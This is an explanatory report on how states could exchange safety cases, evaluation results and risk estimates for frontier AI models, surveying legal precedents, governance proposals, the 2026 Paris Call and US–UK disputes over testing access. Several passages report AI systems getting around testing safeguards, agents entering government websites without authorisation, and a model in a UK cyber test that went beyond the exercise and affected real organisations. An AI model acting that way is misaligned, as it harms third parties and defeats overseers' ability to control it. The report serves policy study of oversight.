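# Exchanging safety cases and evaluation results in international assessments of frontier AI

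## What is an international assessment of a frontier AI model?

An international assessment of a frontier AI model is a set of documents in which one state would tell others how dangerous a new model may be to them, before its developer trains or releases it. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The *home state*, where the developer is based, would send the documents to *receiving states*, which are those the model could harm. Everything the home state sends makes up the *assessment file*. The closest precedent is in environmental law, where governments have long had to warn their neighbours before approving a refinery or power station whose pollution could cross the border.

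### How the harm reaches other countries

Misuse is the simplest route. Developers sell access to their models over the internet, often to anyone who opens an account, so a person in one country can use a model built in another to attack computers in a third, or to get help with a biological weapon. The developer's *safeguards* are the barrier to this. They are measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as refusals, monitoring of users and limits on access. The victims' country usually has no say in how good these safeguards are.

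Stealing a model removes most of its safeguards. A model consists of its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run it. A thief can use the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), proposes a list of incidents that companies would have to report, with unauthorized copying of weights first. A state that receives an assurance based on the developer monitoring its users can rely on it only while the weights have not been stolen, so protecting the weights is also a safeguard.

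Another risk is loss of control, in which a model does harmful things that nobody asked for and its operators fail to stop it. This matters most for *agents*, models that act on their own through software tools. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of Finland published in September, the leaders of some twenty countries and the European Commission wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, relayed a CNN report that OpenAI had acknowledged one such case, in which its agents got into websites run by the US Commerce Department and by the regulator of the US capital markets. Those sites belong to the developer's own government, but an agent working online can reach a ministry's website in Oslo or Nairobi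 just as easily. Staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, point out in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* that an agent that writes code can accidentally put a weakness into a program, and that the people who run the program may live anywhere.

### The duty to assess, notify and consult

International law already imposes a similar duty for risky activities, which courts developed in disputes over rivers, roads and factories. The International Court of Justice restated it in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A state must assess any planned activity that may do significant environmental harm across a border, in a study called a *transboundary assessment*. Where necessary to decide how to prevent the harm, it must also notify other states and consult them in good faith. The *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*,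 adopted by the UN's International Law Commission, give more detail. If the assessment indicates a risk of significant harm abroad, the "State of origin" (the home state, in the terms used here) notifies the states likely to be affected and gives them the assessment, along with "the available technical and all other relevant information" behind it. It then delays its decision for up to six months while it waits for their response, and consults them if they ask, though they cannot veto the activity. It may withhold data vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, but must still provide as much as it can. The Commission's text is still a draft, and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a web page last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on it. However, the Espoo Convention of 1991 requires its parties to take much the same steps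 for listed projects, as IAIA's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* explains.

### Why a factory study does not carry over

People assessing a planned factory can work largely from the drawings, because they know what fuel it will burn, roughly how much sulphur it will emit and how the wind usually blows. A developer planning an AI model knows how much data and computing power it will use, but cannot tell from those figures whether the finished model will be able to break into a bank's computer systems or guide a novice through making a pathogen. The developer has to test the model to find out, and the results depend partly on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into bringing out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. An assessment made before training can therefore only be a forecast, and one made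 before release reports what testers managed to find.

A model can also gain new capabilities after it has been tested and approved, because people build new tools around it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) allows for this in an example safety case. The conclusion includes a margin for one year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, and for a set amount of extra training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case. In environmental law, *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (International Law Commission, 2001) similarly gives the example of a perfectly safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, at which point the duties begin to apply. Such changes are much more frequent with AI models, because people keep finding new ways to get more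 out of them.

The law also fits AI models poorly. The Court was writing about harm to the environment. The 2001 articles also cover harm to people and property, but only where the harm comes through an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission read that phrase narrowly. The activity must itself have a physical quality, and the harm must flow from that quality. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the risk that the explosives go off by accident is a consequence of stockpiling, but the risk that someone fires the weapons in a war is not. Misuse of a model resembles firing the weapons, and an agent that escapes control resembles the accidental explosion, though it is doubtful that software in a data centre has the physical quality the Commission had in mind.

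*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead bases the duty on the right to life. Human rights bodies have held that a state must act against threats to life, including those no human causes, such as natural disasters. They have also held that a state can be responsible for serious harm to people abroad when the cause is on its own territory. On the paper's reasoning, the same principles cover the development of dangerous AI. Partnership on AI staff wrote more cautiously in Just Security that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care over AI agents that companies develop on their territory. Their caution seems about right, because no court decision on AI settles the matter.

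Even if the duty applies, it does not specify what an assessment must cover. The Court repeated in 2025 that customary law leaves each state to decide this in its own legislation or approval process, with regard to the nature and size of the project and its likely effects. This matters less for a factory, because engineers on both sides of the border measure sulphur in the same units. Governments have no such common measures for AI models yet. A home state could therefore send very little information and claim to have met its duty, and the receiving state would have no agreed standard by which to challenge that claim.

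*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that both the likelihood and the severity of AI risks are indeterminate, so prevention in advance is insufficient and governments should give more attention to mechanisms that respond after harm occurs. This is a good reason to distrust a single confident estimate of risk, but a weaker reason against sharing the evidence, because a state that must prepare for harm of unknown size has more use for whatever the developer has found.

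### What the file would hold

Three kinds of material make up the core of the file, and a new road bridge offers an everyday counterpart to each.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Its result is like an engineer's measurement of how far a bridge sags when loaded lorries are parked on it.

A *safety case* is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. It is like an engineer's written explanation of why a bridge's small sag, given its steel and a 40-tonne limit, means that the bridge will hold.

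A *risk estimate* gives the likelihood and size of a harm, either in numbers or in ranked words such as "low" or "high". For example, the engineer might estimate that the chance of a collapse in any one year is one in a million.

The results are the evidence, the safety case is the argument, and the estimate is the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues, who divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, give a worked example that includes all three. In the example, the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The argument is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it stays below certain red lines, which are levels of dangerous ability that experts have helped to set. The evidence that it stays below them comes from evaluation reports and a report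 from outside testers who tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. If the argument and evidence hold, the risk is below the unacceptable level. Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound for a real model.

Suppose a model fails forty out of fifty laboratory-planning tasks. Estimating the probability of an epidemic from that score requires assumptions about who would misuse the model and what else those people would need. Foreign readers who disagree with the estimate will mostly dispute these assumptions. Readers who receive only the estimate have to take it on trust, while those who receive only the test scores have to guess which ones matter.

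International law already treats risk as a combination of the likelihood and size of harm. The International Law Commission defined it this way in its commentary, and the 2001 articles cover both a low probability of disastrous harm and a high probability of lesser but still significant harm. The worst outcomes people fear from frontier models, if they are unlikely, would fall into the first category.

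### Who does what

The developer knows the most about the model and would write most of the assessment. It trains the model, runs most of the tests and drafts the safety case. In the domestic process that Buhl and colleagues describe, a reviewer inside or outside the company then examines the safety case before it goes to decision-makers such as the board of directors or a regulator. An international exchange adds a reader in another country. If the exchange followed the environmental rules, that reader could ask questions and object, but the home state would still make the decision.

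The home state would receive the developer's material, check it as far as it can, add what its own agencies know and send the file to the receiving states. Much of the checking would fall to an *AI safety or security institute*, a government body that tests advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A receiving state with its own institute could have its specialists read the file, but many states don't have one.

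A home state can forward only the information it has. According to Görgen, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026, which President Trump also signed. It recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and assigns no public authority to receive reports. A government that relied on that commitment alone would have little to forward.

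### No treaty requires it yet

As of early December 2026, no treaty obliges a home state to send other states an assessment of an AI model before its developer trains or releases it. In their September call, the leaders of the governments most in favour of oversight asked companies for mandatory testing before release, and asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published as a diplomatic statement. The signatories called the risks of frontier models "inherently global". They committed to a common framework for evaluation and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They also committed,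 in general terms, to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They were more tentative about serious incidents, recognising the value of stronger reporting arrangements and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris text, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists both as absent from the September one. Their absence matters because most of the leading developers are based in one or the other, so these two states would have the most files to send. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the United States does not think global controls are needed, while China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework.

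## Who has proposed such an exchange, and what would each proposal have states share?

AI scientists, academics and, since September 2026, heads of government have proposed ways for states to learn about the risks of one another's frontier models. Most of these proposals have the developer report to its own government but give little detail on what that government should share with other states.

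### Safety cases that go to the home government

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) sets the strictest standard for a safety case. It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between AI scientists from China and Western countries. The scientists proposed "early-warning thresholds" of capability. A model below them would need only limited testing. If a model exceeded them, its developer would have to submit a safety case to its domestic authorities before deploying it. The safety case would have to be a quantitative analysis good enough to "convince the scientific community that their system design is safe". The scientists set this standard because they think tests give only a coarse understanding of a model. The example safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies mainly on test results, so it would probably fall short.

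Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. States could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. The checks would continue after release. For example, software could test whether the safety case's assumptions still held, and shut the model down if someone ran it in conditions the case did not cover.

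The statement proposes an international body that would bring together the national safety authorities and ensure that every state adopted a few minimum measures, including a register of models, disclosures and "tripwires" (warning signs that trigger a response). It gives other states no right to see the safety case, and IDAIS left open what a developer would have to disclose and whether foreign authorities would see the disclosures. States would work towards recognising one another's rules, and could restrict market access for those that did not meet global standards. The scientists also wanted governments and philanthropists to fund research into ways of checking a developer's test results without exposing its secrets. They hoped that states could later use such methods to check one another's claims.

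*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that relies more on testing. A developer could train a model above a set amount of computing power only if AI safety institutes were convinced that the risk was acceptable. The institutes, or other public bodies, would test the model at intervals during training, with some access to its inner workings as well as its answers. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure that development paused. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and the paper concludes that it could be effective only if the United States and China joined.

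The institutes would also decide how much computing power should trigger these duties, which would determine how many models need an assessment. The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put the threshold between 10^21 and 10^25 arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

Under this treaty, the institutes "may also require" safety cases to prove that risks stay below quantified levels. Scholefield and colleagues cite as a model the US nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in ten thousand per year, but they did not propose an equivalent figure for AI.

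The treaty's provisions also do not settle which institutes would see the evidence. According to the paper's abstract, an international network of institutes would have the power to pause development. If the network made that decision jointly, the British institute, for example, would need to see the evidence on an American model. But the paper also repeats an argument by Ziosi and colleagues that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, because those tests require deep access and security clearances. The other institutes would then have to recognise its results without seeing all the evidence behind them.

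### Facts about a planned training run

A government that hears about a dangerous model only when the developer announces it has little time to prepare. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, worked out what developers could disclose earlier. He started from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies promised to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate. They also said that they should give "trusted actors, including their respective home governments" the details that they could not publish. Belfield proposed eight items for them to share:

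- the dates on which they expect training to begin and end
- how much computing power they expect to use
- a description of the training data, including how much of it is biological sequence data
- how capable they expect the model to be, and whether it will come close to any risk threshold
- how they will watch for new capabilities and risks during training
- where the data centres are, who owns them, what energy source they use and how much computing power they have
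- the measures that protect the training process and the weights
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks or months

A government could check some of these items against others. The length of training, the computing power and the amount of data together roughly indicate how capable a model will be. If a developer reported a very large training run but predicted a modest model, its government would have reason to ask why.

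Belfield expected the extra work to be small, because companies already hold all of this information. Secrecy is a harder problem, because dates and computing power can reveal a company's costs and release plans to its competitors, and details of its security can help an attacker. He suggested that a company could tell the public that its security is sufficient, and tell its government which of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, it has reached. For most of the commercially sensitive items, he wrote that the drawbacks and benefits of publication "must be weighed against one another", but did not say which were greater.

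Belfield did not name foreign governments among the recipients, so they would get only the public part unless a company counted them as trusted actors. He also proposed no penalty for a company that shares too little. He relied instead on accountability, since after training people could compare the testing that a company had promised with the testing that took place.

### An agency that certifies national rules

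*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Other states would have a larger role under this proposal, though the developer would still report to its own government. Before a large training run, the developer might have to submit a structured case that the run itself was acceptably safe, with evidence on the expected capabilities, the project's security and the testing plans. Before release, it would hand over its test results, and government institutes would run their own tests. In time, the national regulator could gain the power to refuse permission for the training or the release.

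Institutes in different countries would share their results, at least in confidence with partners and probably also in public with some details removed. Belfield expected them to want to exchange other information too, such as when a company planned to begin training, or collections of potentially dangerous answers to test prompts. The agency would develop common standards, which could cover the details of safety cases, and would monitor whether companies and states followed them. It could start by comparing what companies published with what they had promised and with the institutes' findings. Remote monitoring and inspections of data centres might follow. Belfield wanted pilot projects first, to find procedures that would keep inspectors from accidentally spreading information they came across.

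Under Belfield's plan, a state whose rules the agency had not certified could not import the most advanced AI chips. This threat is serious because many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three companies, but it would worry importers more than the countries that control the supply. The plan builds on existing chip export controls, and the United States, which has the most important of these controls and many of the leading developers, would have little to fear from it. Belfield acknowledged that the plan would be much less compelling if AI progress stopped depending on ever more computing power.

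Trager and colleagues had proposed a similar body in 2023, an International AI Organisation that would certify whether states comply with international standards. Scholefield and colleagues explain that certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Belfield's agency would look more closely at individual companies and data centres, though he considered the difference a matter of degree. Both schemes would certify a country's rules, so a government in Nairobi would learn that the United States regulates its developers properly, but not what the newest American model can do.

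### What governments asked for in 2026

Norway and Finland led the September "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which is on the Finnish president's website. The leaders wanted mandatory testing before release. They also wanted companies' safety protocols to include "independent evaluation", with "sufficient access to assess risks" for qualified evaluators. They did not define sufficient access, which could mean anything from chatting with the finished model to examining its weights. They also did not say who should receive the results.

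They asked governments to coordinate common standards and to strengthen transparency, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also wanted countries in all regions to have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation", which would matter most to states without an institute of their own. They came closest to proposing an international assessment when they asked UN members to explore an institution that would, among other tasks, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Somebody would first have to tell the institution that a model had crossed a threshold, and presumably show it some evidence. They did not specify who would do this or what the evidence would be.

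The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, published two days later, lists France, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and South Korea among the countries that, like the United States and China, had not signed. It cautions that declining to sign is different from opposing the principle. France, for example, soon hosted a declaration of its own.

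That declaration, the November Paris Call, is longer and covers disclosure in more detail. In the version on Government.nl, the signatories commit to strict compliance with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The developers' commitment is weaker. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but will support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outside testers little access today could argue that it need not give them more. Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026) also notes that independent experts' access to the most powerful models has yet to be specified.

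Besides publishing non-sensitive findings, the signatories agreed to create a public repository that "could encompass" protocols for attacking a model to find its weaknesses, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. The declaration does not specify which findings are sensitive or who decides. It also sets no date for publication, so a foreign government might read the results months after its own citizens started using the model.

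The Paris text is more precise about incidents than the September one. It covers "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm, and under it, governments would share such information with one another as well as with companies. The signatories made a general commitment to share information but did not promise any particular report. They also recognised that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Such clarification would help a receiving state after an accident, but would not help it judge a model beforehand.

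The published versions of the Paris call differ by one word. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add verification to this list. The addition has little practical effect, because the rest of the Dutch text contains no method of verification and assigns the task to nobody.

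The lists of signatories differ more. Canada's list has six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Dutch list, from the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits one company, Sakana AI. According to Technomedia, the Élysée's list that same day had twelve states, including Kenya but not Japan or the United Kingdom. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which may explain some of the differences, but not why Japan and the United Kingdom are on the Dutch list and missing from the Élysée's longer one. It is therefore uncertain whether the United Kingdom, which has one of the leading institutes, has signed.

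Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Technomedia also lists xAI among the companies that did not sign, and notes that Google, Meta and xAI had all made commitments in Seoul in 2024.

The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris text has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc also notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The objection is fair, since the declaration has no deadlines or penalties and gives no international body the power to check whether signatories comply. Without a shared limit, a developer could publish an alarming result and still release the model if its national authorities allowed it. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a commitment to disclose known risks, and other governments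 can now ask them what they have disclosed.

### Full file, summary or certificate

These proposals suggest that a receiving state could get the full assessment file, a summary with test results, or only a certificate from a body that has read the file.

None of the proposals clearly requires a home state to send the full file. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty would come closest, if the network of institutes decided jointly whether to pause a model. The best argument for sending the full file is that the receiving state knows things the home state does not. Suppose a model can break into a type of outdated software. The home state may consider this a small problem because few of its companies still use that software, while the receiving state knows that half of its hospitals do. With the full file, the receiving state's specialists can work out the risk to their own country, and they may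 also notice mistakes that the developer and its government missed. But the file could contain commercial secrets, weaknesses in the developer's security, or details that would help someone build a weapon.

The Paris Call's published findings are a summary with results, as are the redacted test results that institutes would share as a step towards Belfield's proposed agency. The public part of his list for training runs would also fit this design, although before training it could contain only forecasts. A summary can reach every state at once, and a standard format would let readers compare models. It is also the only design that leading developers have already endorsed, at least in outline. Its weakness is that the sender chooses what to leave out. A neighbouring state would want to know if a model gives real help with making a pathogen, but a developer or government would probably classify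 that finding as sensitive.

A certificate discloses the least, so it is the easiest design for rivals to accept. It is also useful to a state without specialists to read test results, and other states can easily attach consequences to it. Belfield proposes consequences involving chips, and Trager and colleagues propose ones involving trade. IDAIS's statement proposes something similar to a certificate, since national authorities would read the safety cases and other states would recognise those authorities' rules.

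But a body that certifies models needs a reliable way to tell safe ones from dangerous ones. In 2024 the UK institute stated that evaluations could not yet provide confident assurances that a system is safe, as Scholefield and colleagues note. Certifying a country's rules avoids this difficulty, because an inspector can check whether a regulator follows the agreed steps without judging any model. However, a state that received that certificate would still know very little about the model it was worried about.

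Most of the proposals leave the file's contents largely unspecified. The September call requires testing but does not list any tests or results to share. The Paris Call gives examples of what its repository could hold but makes none compulsory. The treaty paper makes tests mandatory and requires the institutes to consider the broad dangers of loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use, but it does not specify which tests to run or which evidence a safety case should contain. Belfield's agency would have to write its standards after it was set up. IDAIS is precise about how convincing a safety case must be, but much less so about its contents. The only itemised list is Belfield's from 2025. He wrote it for the public and home governments, and most of it concerns a model that does not exist yet.

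## What do governments already exchange about frontier models?

Government institutes regularly exchange advice on how to test frontier models. They exchange their findings much more rarely, and as of early December 2026 no government is known to send others anything like a full assessment file. Britain has come closest to getting the evidence without relying on the US government, because American developers have let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test many of their models before release and produce its own results. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked two of those developers to hold their new models back.

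### A network that compares methods

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments agreed to create it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met that November in San Francisco under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK also became its coordinator. The new name omits "safety" and reflects the network's priorities and the pace of AI development, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

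One of the network's stated goals was to share information. Shortly before the first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo discussed what that could include in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They saw little risk in sharing how a country had set up its institute, which models it thought needed testing, testing software, or its definition of an AI incident. They expected institutes to be more guarded about model architecture and elicitation techniques, because a rival could use either to build more powerful systems.

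Deciding whether to share test results was harder. If institutes shared them, a country whose testers had no access to a model would still learn about the model's risks, and institutes would not have to repeat each other's tests. But a company might refuse voluntary testing if it knew other governments would see the results. Results about cyberattacks are also a matter of national security. Adan and colleagues suggested secure channels like those that financial intelligence units use to exchange information across borders. They also thought it might be best to share methods for testing national security risks only among countries that already share intelligence, which would probably leave out some of the network's members, such as Kenya.

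Since then the network has mostly produced material on methods. In February 2026 it published a list of practices and open questions for automated tests. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul later that year, where the network presented its first guidance for outside evaluators and members showed one another their testing tools. Neither announcement mentions a procedure for sharing findings about an unreleased model. Some members may share such findings in confidence, but that would not help governments outside the arrangement.

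In a separate blog post, the Canadian institute argued for "maximum transparency" about what an evaluation was for and how testers ran it, except for sensitive details such as test questions about biological weapons or ways of getting around a model's refusals. Publishing these could help attackers and spoil the test, because developers might end up training later models on the questions. With this approach, a foreign reader could judge whether a test was serious without seeing the dangerous parts. This would be useful guidance for an assessment file, although the network has not adopted it as a rule.

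In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the standards agency that then housed the US testing centre CAISI, says the centre takes part in the network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". In its press release, the British government puts more weight on public trust, which it considers vital if people are to adopt AI. The network has not become a way to warn other states about a dangerous model, which is unsurprising because neither government presents it as one.

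### What the American government learns and no longer publishes

Two members of the network once pooled their findings. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They tested the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and published reports soon after the models came out. The British government therefore had evidence from its own testers at the same time as the American government, and every other government could read a version of it in the reports.

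The American centre has since gained access to more models through testing agreements it signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The government had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to align them with the Commerce Secretary's directions and President Trump's AI plan. The agreements allow tests before and after release, and joint research. The centre's director, Chris Fall, said that independent measurement was essential to understanding the models' implications for national security. This access would have given the United States plenty of evidence to put in an assessment file.

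On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Companies could choose to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly provided for 90 days. The order ruled out any mandatory licence or permission.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, from unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. According to *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (Gil, 2026), which relays the report, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share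 its work with other US agencies. A November Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research, so the pause seems to have lasted.

Concern about misuse is a good reason to leave some details out of a public report, but a weaker reason to stop the reports altogether, because readers abroad can learn that a model is unusually good at breaking into computers without learning how. CAISI's reports were also one of the few sources of American government findings that every state could use, including those outside the network.

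The administration kept the testing framework secret too. On 4 August officials went through a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only companies that might take part would learn the details. She could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside researchers, or something else. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that the country could not regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information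 Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Anything the United States sent abroad would be much less useful if it kept its methods secret. If it told the Japanese government only that a new model had passed its review, Japanese officials would not know which dangers the testers had looked for, how hard they had tried to bring out the model's abilities, or what result would have counted as a failure, so they could only decide whether to trust the Americans. An assessment file therefore needs to describe the tests as well as the results, in at least as much detail as the Canadian institute recommends.

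### The dispute over British access

A British test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 shows what a foreign government can learn from its own testing. AISI gave the model an exercise in which it had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, and AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet. Ordinary users could not have run this test because they cannot switch off the safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October.

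The incident also shows that testing by other governments can cause harm, as this test did. AISI no longer connects models to the internet by default in its cyber tests. A home state could reasonably use such an incident to argue for limits on foreign testing, although American officials did not mention it among their reported reasons for what followed.

By then the US government had shown that it could cut off foreign access. In June it placed export controls on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, because the Commerce Department was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. The controls effectively banned foreign users until Anthropic strengthened the models' security. In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, which developers had previously decided themselves. A White House official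 responded that the White House does not approve AI releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' republication of the CNBC report.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before, and that American organisations were able to vet the model. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". The British government avoided criticising the company and said that AISI continued to work closely with it. AISI still had access to some new models, and tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week.

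On 24 September Politico reported a broader restriction. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, that the developers were American companies, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

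It is unclear whether Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of this request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says that a White House order prompted the company to do so, while Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. The model came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, so either the government had asked earlier in private or the company had acted on its own. If the policy covered every new frontier model, the British test of Astra is a little puzzling, unless American testers had already finished with it.

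The United States asked to go first, a milder demand than a ban. A government that learns a model can break into common software has good reason to repair its own systems before the news spreads. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so the same reasoning supports early access for Britain. The order of testing also matters when companies release models quickly. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were already on sale when the request became public, so any British test would have come after British customers had started using them.

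On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, interprets the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. Neither the White House nor the companies had replied to Reuters, so the public has no official explanation. Butcher expected further friction because Britain wants common international safety standards, while President Trump has argued that developers should largely police themselves.

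Britain is a close ally of the United States, and Bloomberg calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. AISI still lost access to important new models for several weeks, and none of the reports mentions a binding agreement it could have invoked. Developers let AISI test their models voluntarily, and in September their own government asked them to stop. Most other states would have less influence over either decision.

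This makes a written file more attractive than the British example might suggest. Direct testing gives better evidence, because the receiving state chooses the questions and sees the answers. However, it requires new permission for every model, and AISI could not tell from its findings on Mythos 5 how much more Mythos 5.1 could do. If the home state had a duty to send the test results, methods and safety case for each new version, a receiving state would still have something to examine when its testers were shut out. The duty would be less useful if the home state could suspend it as easily as the White House suspended British access.

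A foreign reader would also want to know who had supervised the American tests. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The day after news of the reversal, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In November an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The move might give the testers more influence over what happens to a dangerous model. It also means that the official whose office had asked companies to hold models back from Britain would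 help oversee the tests on which an American assessment would rely.

### The United States and China

The United States and China are not publicly known to have exchanged safety cases, test results or risk estimates for a frontier model. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but announced no arrangement for sharing evidence. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026), a briefing prepared for a policy dialogue in July, suggests that relations on AI have not improved much since then.

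China does not belong to the network of institutes. In 2024 Adan and colleagues wrote that the United States and its allies might not want the Chinese government to join, even though China is an important AI developer. They suggested admitting individual Chinese experts, university centres and research organisations as associates or observers, with access to only part of what full members shared. The membership has not changed since 2024, and the American government, which takes part to "counter authoritarian influence", is unlikely to propose China.

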